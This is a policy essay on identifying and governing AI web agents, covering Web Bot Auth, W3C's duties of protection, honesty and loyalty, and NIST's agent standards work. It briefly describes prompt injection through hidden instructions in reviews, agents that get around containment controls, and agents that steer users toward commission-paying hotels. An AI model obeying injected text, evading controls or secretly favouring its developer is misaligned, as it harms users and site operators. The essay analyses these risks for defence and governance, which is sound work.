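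The card could make robots.txt more useful for agents. The railway can write a rule for ExampleAgent but can't tell whether a visitor using that name is really ExampleAgent. With a signature and a card, it could match the visitor to the rule and see in its logs whether the agent complied. This would only work for signed requests, and only if the developer applied robots.txt to user-triggered requests.

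The card contains the developer's own claims. If it gives a maximum of ten requests per minute, the railway can check that against its logs, but it can't check whether the agent asks the traveller before paying. A signed card would at least show who made these promises, which could matter if the developer later broke one.

### An identifier for the user behind the agent

Many people may use the same agent, and a site that sees only the agent can't treat them differently. To solve this, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World ID system for proving that someone is a unique human, proposed Trusted Agent Delegation on 5 November 2026. It would give sites an identifier for each user as well as the agent's identity. There would be several levels of identification, depending on what the site needs.

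Biometric Update recounts Cloudflare's example of a personal assistant called Ezra who runs errands for four clients. When one client disputes a purchase, the shop can't prve which of them ordered it. When another client tries to guess passwords at a bank, the bank can only ban Ezra, and the other three lose access too. ChatGPT Agent creates the same problem on a larger scale, because requests for many users come from the same group of servers.

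The proposal would probably help most before a user logs in, or on sites without accounts. Once the traveller logs in, the railway already knows which customer the agent is working for, and can suspend that account alone. An identifier could also show that the agent bought the ticket for a particular traveller, but not that the traveller consented to the price. The proposal includes accountability mechanisms. Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity are still recruiting agent developers, payment companies and identity checkers to work on it. Payment companies and enterprise software makers have their own projects for proving what a user authorised.

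The main objection to signed requests is that they could be used to track people. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, warns that different services might use such identifiers to link one person's activities. She adds that an agent's instructions can reveal more than a list of visited pages. For example, someone might ask for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Meunier and Major avoid much of this risk by leaving users out of the protocol and advising against keys tied to individuals. If a million people share one agent's key, a site can tell from the signature only that one of them visited.

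The effect of giving each user an identifier depends on whether every site receives the same one. A developer could calculate a different identifier for each site from a secret, the user's account and the site's name. The railway could then recognise and block a repeat offender, but it couldn't compare its records with a hotel's to find out where else that traveller had been. However, a fraudster banned by the railway would arrive at the hotel with a clean record. A common identifier would let both sites block the fraudster, but it would also let them track every honest customer. Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity want sites to be able to separate abuse from legitimate use without requiring every user to disclose their identity, which fits separate identifiers better. Sites that want to share reputations will probably push for a common one.

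### Identifying a single session

Before Web Bot Auth existed, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed identifying a different unit, the individual instance of an AI system, such as one chat session. Anyone dealing with an instance could look up, for example, whether the system has a safety certificate, whether it has been involved in incidents and whom to contact to shut it down. Chan and colleagues consider such identifiers most useful where an AI system can have a large effect, such as when it makes payments or contacts people.

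| Proposal | What it identifies | What the railway could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | an address with published keys | recognise the same agent on its next visit |
| Signature Agent Card | the same address, with the developer's description | find a contact and compare conduct with promises |
| Trusted Agent Delegation | a user behind the agent | block one user and keep admitting the others |
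| *IDs for AI Systems* | one instance of the system | report the exact session that went wrong |

Giving each session its own identifier helps protect privacy, because the identifier needn't link one visit to the next. If an agent books the wrong train, the railway can send the session's identifier to the developer, who can find the instructions and clicks in its own logs. The railway doesn't have to learn about the traveller's other trips. But without a link between visits, it couldn't use the identifier to keep out a customer who repeatedly misbehaves.

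Chan and colleagues also want identifiers to lead to safety information, which Web Bot Auth leaves out. The working group could add this with little work by giving the Signature Agent Card an optional link to the developer's safety report and web-conduct policy. A site could then require a recent report before accepting payments from an agent. The signature would confirm which developer published the link, and an outside tester could sign the results in the report so that sites wouldn't have to rely on the developer's own claims.

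## W3C's account of what a user agent owes its user

A hotel can use a signature to identify the company that built the agent on its booking page, but the traveller wants to know whether the agent works for them or for that company. "User agent" is the web's old term for software that acts for a person, and the User-Agent string is named after it. In October 2026 the Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which looks after the overall design of the web at W3C, published *User Agents*, a note that lists three duties such software owes its user: protection, honesty and loyalty.

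The principle behind these duties is older than the TAG's note. RFC 8890, *The Internet is for End Users*, which Mark Nottingham wrote in August 2020, recommends that the IETF favour end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties. The RFC is only informational and is addressed to the people who write internet standards. The TAG's note applies the same principle to user agents.

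### Which software counts

The note defines a user agent as any software that interacts with outside websites on behalf of its user, whether it only displays pages or also takes actions the user has requested or authorised. Browsers are the most common kind, but the definition also covers search engines, voice assistants and generative AI systems that summarise pages or act on them, so it includes every web agent.

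Some products are only partly user agents. A travel app might show its developer's own hotel offers and also open hotels' websites. The duties apply only to the part that opens outside content, as long as the app makes the boundary clear. If users can't easily see the boundary, the duties also apply to the developer's own content. They would probably extend to the paid offers in a chat window that mixes those offers with results from the open web.

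The TAG also says that an app using another company's WebView, a component that displays web pages inside the app, must meet the duties itself, because a WebView is not a user agent on its own. By the same reasoning, a start-up that rents its model and browser could not pass the duties on to its suppliers.

### One hotel booking, three duties

Suppose a traveller asks an agent for a quiet room in Lisbon for two nights, at no more than €150 a night. Two hotels fit. The first costs €120 a night and pays the agent's developer nothing. The second costs €140 a night and pays the developer a 10% commission, €28 for the stay.

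**Protection** means that visiting a page should be safe, and that sites should learn only what is necessary and what the user is willing to share. The agent gives the hotel a name, dates and a means of payment, but withholds the €150 limit, which the hotel could use to set its price. User agents should also help users avoid deception. For this agent, deception would include instructions hidden in guest reviews, although the note's examples concern older threats, such as malicious code and tracking cookies.

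**Honesty** means explaining what is happening, and what is likely to happen next, in terms the user can understand. If the agent does things the user can't easily see, it must show which sources it used, what it did and what resulted. The TAG seems to have added this requirement with AI in mind, because an earlier W3C draft had only two sentences on honesty, about explaining things clearly and at suitable times. Before booking, the agent should tell the traveller which sites it compared and that the second hotel pays a commission. The note doesn't mention commissions, but it does describe a browser as dishonest if the browser collects account details and then quietly uses them to target advertising.

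**Loyalty** means putting the user's interests above those of the developer and everyone else. The agent should recommend the €120 room unless the other one suits this traveller better, for example because it is quieter. A user agent may collect payment as long as it stays loyal to the user, so the €28 commission is a breach only if it changes the recommendation. A loyal agent must also let the traveller take saved data and passwords to a competitor.

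The traveller can't tell whether the commission made a difference, because "quiet" is a matter of judgement and the agent can always offer a reason. The developer can find out by running the same thousand searches twice, once with all information about commissions removed, and comparing how often the agent recommends hotels that pay commission. This test would miss an agent that searches only paying hotels, so the developer would also need to check which sources the agent searches.

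Proposals for a legal duty of loyalty differ on how much disclosure can achieve. *Designing Loyalty*, a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, calls for a duty to act in the user's best interests, free from undisclosed conflicts of interest. According to the news site Forkast, *Designing Loyalty* argues that disclosure rules are not enough because users often can't see such conflicts. Forkast also describes the AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft that US Senator Mark Warner released on 29 June 2026, which would prohibit agents from secretly favouring suppliers that pay kickbacks and would not let users waive its duties. A ban on secret preferences might still permit open ones, and disclosing the developer's commission does little for a traveller who never sees the cheaper room.

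### A note without binding force

The TAG published the document as a Group Note, which is not binding and which neither W3C nor its members endorse. Its editors, Jeffrey Yasskin of Google and Sarven Capadisli, an invited expert, intend the duties to take effect through the standards that user agents implement. The earlier draft stated that a user agent "must serve" its user's interests, but the final text uses "serves", which is less like a rule.

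W3C's specification for browser access to cameras and microphones turns the general duty of honesty into rules on privacy indicators, which a tester can check on a screen. A specification for agents could do the same for commissions by requiring a notice next to each recommendation that earns the developer money. The editors list specification writers and regulators among their intended readers, so the note could still influence binding rules that others write.

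### The strategy paper and the October meeting

Le Hegaret's strategy paper, which isn't a standard either, appeared two days before the note as a basis for discussion at TPAC, W3C's annual meeting. He observes that agents have not bypassed browsers on a large scale to connect directly to companies' software, though many people expected this a year earlier. One reason is that browsers already isolate sites from each other, handle logins and let a person step in. He concludes that browsers and agents will have to work together as user agents.

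The paper names several risks, including prompt injection, which Le Hegaret compares to cross-site scripting, an attack that runs malicious code inside a trusted page. Agents also carry data from one context into another, and developers may train models on that data. Users may not meaningfully consent to what an agent does for them. Search engines sent sites visitors in return for permission to crawl, but site operators have no systematic equivalent with agents.

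KIberblick's *W3C will Regeln für KI-Agenten im Web* (2026), a German trade article, reports that the Strategy Team proposes to address these risks with nine principles that supplement W3C's existing ethical ones, and with work for particular groups.

| Area | Problem or gap | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | people who must confirm every step stop reading | real consent before consequential actions; a view of what the agent did; undo where possible |
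| Payment | an agent can spend its user's money | spending limits, permissions the user can revoke, receipts, a way to complain |
| Security | separating sites from each other doesn't protect an agent that obeys text on a page | threat models for agents and for AI features in browsers |
| Delegation | agents may need users' passwords | a way to prove that an agent acts for someone without knowing the password |
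| Privacy | agents remember things and move data between sites | privacy reviews of memory, data flows and logs; possibly a mode without memory |
| Accessibility | sites may put instructions for agents into labels meant for screen readers | guidelines against doing so |
| Openness | some agents might work only with partner sites | no such agents, and no AI channels that replace pages people can use |

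Most of these proposals limit what an agent may do without making it loyal to the user. If the traveller sets a spending limit of €300, the agent can still book the more expensive room for €280, obtain consent and supply a receipt. The proposal on openness comes closest to addressing the commission problem, because it opposes agents that work only with partners.

The paper also leaves open whether sites should offer agents separate actions or improve their ordinary page code. WebMCP is a proposal that would let a site offer agents structured actions, such as "reserve a room", so that they needn't click through its pages. Cloud Four's *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* favours the response from Apple's Safari team, which is to look first for improvements to ordinary page code that also help people and assistive technology. That approach would benefit more people, but it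 is easier to attach a rule to a defined action than to a click. For example, a hotel could require consent for "reserve a room" wherever that action appears.

Hidde de Vries, who sits on W3C's Advisory Board, reports in *Reflections from TPAC 2026* (2026) that "broad consensus" emerged at TPAC to form an Agentic Web Working Group. The Strategy Team had proposed that the group deal with security, privacy, agents' identity and the relation between WebMCP and existing page code. This is progress from the previous year's meeting, where the session recorded in W3C's *AI Agents and The Web* (2025) was still about how to structure the conversation. However, no charter appears to have followed by December 2026.

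### What the agent owes the hotel

An agent owes all three duties to its user. It must tell the traveller the truth, but the note doesn't require it to be truthful to the hotel. It could reserve refundable rooms at ten hotels, keep the best one and cancel the other nine at the last permitted moment. The traveller would know and benefit, while nine hotels would lose the chance to sell a room. Perplexity could likewise have defended labelling Comet as Chrome as loyalty to customers who wanted to keep using Comet on Amazon. The duty of protection may even be a reason for an agent not to identify itself, since it says user agents should reveal as little as possible.

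The order of priority in W3C's design principles, as quoted by Cloud Four, puts users first, then page authors, then browser makers. The hotel's interests as a site operator would thus rank below the traveller's but above the developer's interest in its commission. This order guides people who write specifications, and it doesn't set a limit on how much trouble an agent may cause nine hotels to save one traveller a few euros.

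In *What's Missing in the ‘Agentic’ Story*, Nottingham describes the browser as an agent for sites as well as for its user. Site owners want pages to display predictably and want some idea of how people use them, while users want accessibility tools and no tracking. Standards bodies negotiate these trade-offs in public, and users can switch browsers if theirs represents them badly.

The TAG's note includes one such bargain. Around 2012, browser makers and W3C feared that copyright owners would keep films off the web unless browsers could prevent copying. They eventually agreed on a specification, Encrypted Media Extensions, under which a user who plays a protected film automatically accepts restrictions on copying it. Yasskin and Capadisli call this a "credible commitment", in which the user agent helps its user accept a limit that a site demands in return for a service. They consider such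 a commitment loyal if it restricts only the use of that service and leaves the user free to go without it. They acknowledge that many people regard the bargain over films as a mistake. W3C was still revising the specification in October 2026.

A similar commitment could solve the problem of the ten reservations. Hotels would accept bookings from agents committed to holding only one room per traveller per night, and the agent's software would enforce the limit. This seems to meet the note's conditions, but a single hotel can't arrange it because it doesn't see reservations made elsewhere. Agents and hotels would need a shared format and some way to check compliance. W3C's *Agent-to-Web Framework (A2WF) Community Group* could provide the format, since it aims to let sites publish machine-readable rules for agents' actions. Someone would still have to negotiate the commitment. Hotels could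 meanwhile protect themselves by charging deposits, but this would also make booking harder for people who don't use agents.

### Another user agent, or something else

Capadisli argues in W3C's *TAG Note explained* (2026) that AI agents are user agents, as browsers are. In his view, the duties follow from the relationship between software and user, regardless of how a developer builds the software. Browsers already block advertising and fill in forms for their users, and an agent goes further in the same direction. Demand from users supports this view. De Vries reports in *Open web vs AI*, his account of a W3C discussion, that several participants stressed how many people want agents' help in finding their way around the web. Excluding agents from the category would also let their developers claim to owe users none of these duties.

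Critics can point first to speed and scale. Hotels can afford free cancellation, for example, partly because few people have the patience to abuse it. The software's role has also changed. The preprint *AI Agents are not ready* points out that a person's click on "book" in a browser expresses the decision, whereas an agent receives only a goal. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency*, a site's operator then has to establish who authorised the agent, for what and for how long.

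In the preprint's comparison, a human agent owes undivided loyalty to one principal, whereas an AI agent's behavior depends on the company that trains the model, the company that hosts it and the agent's developer. Browser makers have commercial interests too, but their users see the hotel's own page and can compare it with others. An agent's user may see only the agent's choice. Nottingham credits users' ability to switch to a competitor with keeping browsers loyal, but this works less well if users can't notice disloyalty. Riedl and Desai find that computer scientists have robust ways of making an agent do what its principal wants and no more, but have thought too little about loyalty.

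Capadisli's argument about what an agent owes its user is convincing. A recommendation bought with a commission harms the traveller in the same way whether it comes from a browser, a search engine or an agent. But the argument doesn't require sites to treat agents like browsers. The note counts search engines as user agents, yet their crawlers have followed robots.txt for decades, so Perplexity's comparison with a human assistant is not enough to exempt Comet from a site's rules. Sites could base those rules on conduct they can measure, such as the number of rooms held at once, and apply the same limits to people and software.

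AI agents also remain user agents despite their developers' control over them, but that control justifies asking developers for more evidence than browser makers have had to give. The hotel agent's developer could publish which hotels the agent searches, which of them pay commissions, and how its recommendations change when it has no commission data.

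## NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative and the parallel work of other bodies

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency that writes technical guidelines but cannot regulate companies, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. By December it had published advice and summaries of comments, but no standard for agents. Its main project on agent identity was still at the planning stage in November.

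### Three lines of work

NIST's web page *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three lines of work. NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines that industry can turn into standards. It also works with developers to remove barriers to open protocols, which let agents from different companies work together. Finally, it researches how agents can prove their identity and develops security tests, partly so that consumers can compare products. *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), a notice from ANSI, the body that coordinates American standards, adds that NIST would announce research and guidelines later.

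The initiative brought together work that NIST had already begun. In January, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had published the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), asking developers, researchers and companies using agents about threats and defences. The answers were due by 9 March and would inform voluntary guidelines (NIST, 2026). On 5 February, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) had released a concept paper on agents' identity and authority. The NCCoE builds example systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them.

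Newer NIST pages use the term "SI agents" for AI agents because a September 2026 executive order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### What NIST had delivered by December

| 2026 | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| January | request for information | security threats to agents, and defences |
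| February | concept paper | identity and authority of agents inside organisations |
| May | summary of the answers to the request | threats, defences and possible roles for government |
| August | blog post | risky habits, such as giving an agent one's password |
| September | final guidelines on protecting tokens | the digital passes that software presents after a login |
| October | ten design tenets | how an identity system for agents should work |
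| October | ten practices for handling incidents | agents that get around controls during training or testing |
| by mid-November | summary of comments on the concept paper | identity and authority of agents |

The token guidelines, which NIST (2026) announced on 15 September, are the most finished item, but they cover tokens in general. The tenets are the most specific to agents. NIST staff and a co-author from the research organisation MITRE published them on 27 October in a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an agent should have its own identity, separate from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and it should leave a record it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology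 does not fully meet every tenet.

The NCCoE plans to demonstrate the tenets in working systems and then publish a practice guide. On 10 November, the abstract for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk by the head of NIST's digital identity programme, still described the project as "planned". A week later, the NCCoE's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, listed its status as "Soliciting Comments". The NCCoE now accepts comments continuously, so that status alone doesn't mean the project is late.

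The incident practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA fit the Medicare breach better than anything else on the list. They apply when an agent acts without instruction in a way that undermines the controls meant to contain it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that the agent is contained before it resumes work, and notify the government. The practices are voluntary, so a developer in OpenAI's position would still have had no deadline.

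### What respondents asked for

The request for information drew over 80 substantive comments, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review of the filings by the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank. Most respondents wanted NIST to extend its existing security frameworks to agents, and trade associations wanted the result to be voluntary. One association of app developers warned NIST that rules that assume every company has the resources of the largest ones could shut out small developers.

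NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents create new security threats and that these threats hold back adoption. Respondents asked the government for practical guidance, information-sharing and promotion of standards.

Several filings argued that a well-trained model isn't enough protection. Perplexity and others wanted at least one fixed check outside the model to block forbidden actions regardless of the model's output. Other filings called for shared tests of agents and a public catalogue of AI vulnerabilities. Anthropic and Microsoft pointed out that federal definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an agent causes harm using access it was given.

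The Technology Policy Institute's review mentions mostly technology, security and telecoms companies and their associations, and no news publishers or travel companies. The review covers only some of the responses, but it suggests that NIST heard more from those who build and protect agents than from those who run the sites that agents visit.

The concept paper drew a much larger response. Galluzzo's abstract puts the number at over 600 responses, while Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports his figure of around 650 emails, most with dozens of pages attached. In its answer to the earlier request, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains login standards, had told NIST that people and agents expect more from identity systems than organisations have put in place. The Digital Chamber, a trade association for the digital-asset industry, asked NIST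 to look beyond agents inside companies to consumer and government agents, which it said may carry risks that company systems don't address.

### Company agents first, public websites later

The concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), limits the project to agents inside organisations. Its example agents manage calendars, analyse security data or write and deploy software. In these cases, a company controls both the agent and the systems it uses. The paper explicitly excludes "external agents from untrusted sources". A railway would put a booking agent it had never dealt with in this category. Later stages of the project might include public-facing or individual agents.

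NIST has since widened the scope to include consumer uses, which Galluzzo said was one of the project's early decisions, and the tenets cover both settings. In its August post, *Back to the Future*, NIST acknowledges that consumer agents are harder to manage. A business has little control over the identity of a customer's agent and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer, especially if the customer has shared a password.

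NIST now intends to work on the railway's problem with identification, but it has shown no comparable interest in how agents behave once they are on a site. The concept paper's questions cover identity, authority, logs and prompt injection, but not whether an agent should follow robots.txt, solve a CAPTCHA or limit its requests. Biometric Update's account of the tenets doesn't mention such rules either.

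### A limited grant instead of a password

NIST's alternative to sharing passwords is delegation, in which the traveller gives the agent a limited permission that the railway can check. OAuth 2.0, a standard that many sites already use when one service asks for access to a user's account on another, supplies the basic method. For a train ticket, it could work like this:

1. The agent sends the traveller to the railway's own login page.
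2. The traveller logs in and sees what the agent wants permission to do, for example to buy one ticket to Paris for up to €80 within the next hour.
3. If the traveller agrees, the railway gives the agent a token that represents this permission.
4. The agent presents the token when it buys the ticket, and the railway checks the purchase against the permission.

The agent never receives the password, and the railway can record that the agent acted for this traveller. Basic OAuth permissions are often broad, such as access to a whole account. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows more detailed permissions, such as the price limit in the example. Another extension ties the token to a cryptographic key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without the key.

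Delegation also limits the damage from prompt injection. If a malicious review contains an instruction to buy five first-class tickets for someone else, the model may obey, but the railway will refuse because the permission covers one ticket for €80. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" attack because the attacker tricks a program into misusing authority that someone else gave it. Biometric Update notes that stopping it takes several of NIST's tenets together, including narrow permissions and access decisions that don't depend on the model's judgement.

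However, the railway has to offer such a system and accept the agent. OAuth tokens usually give access to a programming interface, while web agents mostly click through pages made for people. If a site doesn't offer delegation, or refuses a particular developer as Amazon refused Perplexity, the agent can still use the customer's ordinary login. NIST's August post concludes that consumers will keep sharing passwords unless the secure option is also the easy one. This gives sites a reason to offer delegation but doesn't require them to.

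### Ten other efforts

The table leaves out Web Bot Auth, AIPREF and W3C's papers, whose status the earlier cases establish.

| Body | Document or project | What it governs | Status in late 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO Alliance | agent authentication and payments | proof that an agent acts for a particular user | early work | no |
| Linux Foundation | Model Context Protocol (MCP) | how AI systems reach tools and data | open protocol in use | no |
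| Linux Foundation | Agent2Agent (A2A) | how agents pass tasks to each other | open protocol in use | no |
| Linux Foundation | Agent Name Service | how to look up an agent | under development | no |
| China | national standard on agent interconnection | how agents connect to each other | national standard | only if designated mandatory |
| IETF | WIMSE, Transaction Tokens and related work | identity and authority along a chain of programs | emerging specifications | no |
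| OpenID Foundation | AuthZEN | how software asks whether an action is allowed | specification | no |
| ITU | focus group on trust and identity | agents' identity, authority and accountability | collecting use cases | no |
| ISO and IEC | ISO/IEC 42001 | how an organisation manages its AI | published in 2023 | only through a contract or law |
| European Union | digital identity framework | signed proof of a person's identity or authority | agent use not settled | EU law, but no rules for web agents |

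The FIDO Alliance is the industry group behind passkeys, which replace passwords with a key on the user's device. It is looking at ways to issue agents their own means of authentication, tied to a user's identity. In August, NIST described this work as being in its early phases. A valid passkey can show that a user approved an agent, but not that the user wanted a particular purchase the agent made. Biometric Update reports that iProov, an identity company, raised this problem at FIDO's conference.

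Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, and it is now housed at the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. AI systems use MCP to find and operate outside tools, such as a calendar or a timetable database. The protocol relies on OAuth for permission. It also has a small rule of conduct for agents, which can ask users for more information during a task. NIST notes that the protocol includes a warning against using this feature to request sensitive information.

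Google introduced the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation. With A2A, one company's AI travel agent could request a room from another company's hotel agent. Both agents have to support the protocol, so it does little for an agent that opens an ordinary hotel website.

An Agent Name Service would let others look up an agent by name, as the domain name system lets a browser find a website. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, promoted a version based on domains in its response to NIST's request. A site could then check which company an agent claims to come from, but the check would be vulnerable to lookalike domains, as Web Bot Auth is.

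China's national standard covers connections between agents, so its subject is closer to A2A's than to that of robots.txt. Chinese law distinguishes mandatory national standards from recommended ones, so a national standard isn't automatically binding on companies.

At the IETF, Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) deals with how running programs identify themselves to each other across different systems. Transaction Tokens would carry information about a user's permission from one program to the next, and are meant to help limit each program to the authority it needs. If the booking agent handed payment to a second agent, the railway's systems could trace the request back to the traveller. AuthZEN, from the OpenID Foundation, gives software a standard way to check with a separate service whether an action is allowed. All three suit systems whose operators have agreed to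 work together.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has set up a focus group with an interest in government services. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that the group's first in-person meeting was due to start on 30 November 2026. The ITU is working with the World Bank, which wants every grant of authority to record who gave it, who may act, what they may do and whether they may pass it on. Under its digital identity framework, the EU is testing signed credentials that could carry this information.

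ISO/IEC 42001 is the most established and least specific standard in the table. It describes how an organisation should manage AI, so a company could follow it and still build an agent that ignores a site's refusals. Respondents to NIST cited it as a framework to build on.

### Where the efforts overlap

Six of the ten efforts concern an agent's identity or the authority it acts under: those of FIDO, the IETF, the OpenID Foundation, the ITU, the EU and the Agent Name Service. NIST's tenets and Web Bot Auth also concern identity or authority. The booking agent could have a signing key for Web Bot Auth, a registered name, a FIDO authenticator tied to the traveller, and a WIMSE identity for the program running on the developer's server.

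Some of this is a useful division of labour. The key identifies the developer's address, the authenticator connects the agent to a user, and the workload identity shows which program is running. But the railway needs to combine all three to decide about one purchase, and a start-up has to pay for each system it supports. NIST could help by testing in its laboratory whether the systems work together.

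MCP, A2A and the Chinese standard form a smaller group that deals with connections between machines. They overlap less with the identity work because they can use its methods to check who is connecting.

### Four explanations for the missing standard

Part of the delay is because the products are new. Galluzzo said that standards are normally much more mature when the NCCoE starts a project like this. At a webinar in November, a World Bank specialist said that existing systems are strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, but that a way to confirm the action falls within the agent's authority was still "to be built". Even so, MCP reached NIST's list of standards under consideration 15 months after its launch. Developers adopt a new protocol quickly when their products can't connect without it. Newness also can't explain why the dispute over robots.txt remains open, since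 the file dates from 1994.

There is weaker evidence that standards are missing because so many bodies are involved. The bodies share many of the same building blocks, especially OAuth, and respondents mostly want NIST to extend existing standards. Galluzzo described a community split between people who favor gradual change and a smaller group who want to start over. Overlap may well delay a common way to identify agents, but duplication does not seem to be the main obstacle, since there are hardly any competing rules for how agents should behave on public sites.

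Sites want different rules for agents, as two airlines show. United said on 11 November 2026 that it would block unauthorised agents, after seeing exposed personal data, unintended purchases and misuse of frequent-flyer accounts. Delta lets agents book through customers' accounts and holds the customers responsible. The comparison comes from *Indicio*, Biometric Update's account of a webinar. The company that gave the webinar sells identity technology for agents, so the account may overstate the need for such products, but the two policies do differ.

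A standard could accommodate such differences. United and Delta could publish opposite rules in the same format, as sites with opposite crawling policies do in robots.txt. The harder question is whether a site's refusal of an agent overrides its customer's choice to use it. AIPREF's long dispute and Amazon's lawsuit suggest that developers and sites won't settle this soon.

Weak enforcement explains more than the standards' newness or overlap does. Nothing in the table requires a web agent to identify itself to a site or obey the site's rules, and an agent that does neither can often still load the page. Payments are different because someone can refuse them. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer, said at FIDO's conference that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules. If card companies demanded proof that a customer had authorised an agent's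 purchase, developers would have a strong reason to provide it. Government buyers could similarly write NIST's tenets into their contracts, though NIST itself can't impose them.

Disagreement over who decides and weak enforcement are therefore the best explanations for the lack of rules on access and behaviour. Each problem makes the other worse, since developers have little reason to compromise on a rule that nobody can enforce. The lack of a standard for identifying agents has more to do with unfinished work, and that standard will probably come first.

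### What the efforts leave out

None of the ten efforts covers published safety information about particular agents. ISO/IEC 42001 concerns how an organisation manages AI, and the identity projects would at most show a site who built an agent. NIST comes closer, because it has promised security tests that consumers could use to compare products. To fill the gaps in the AI Agent Index, it would have to test named agents with their usual tools and permissions and publish the results. Respondents made similar requests, for shared tests and a vulnerability catalogue.

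The ten efforts also lack general rules for behaviour on a site. A permission to buy one ticket limits what the agent can buy, but it doesn't limit how many pages the agent may open first or cover what it should do when it meets a CAPTCHA. W3C's proposed Agent-to-Web Framework, which is not in the table, is meant to address this gap but is still a community project.

These efforts only partly cover permission to enter a site and duties to the user. Delegation lets a cooperating site and its customer agree on what an agent may do, but it doesn't settle what happens if the site refuses. Neither delegation nor the spending limits that W3C's strategy paper proposes makes the agent loyal to its user.

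NIST could examine several of these gaps in its planned consumer demonstration. Most identity demonstrations involve parties that have already agreed to work together, so NIST could add a public booking site that has never dealt with the agent's developer and have the site refuse the agent on some visits. This would show whether the site can identify the agent, whether the agent stops when refused, and what it tells its user. NIST could then publish the results by product and version.
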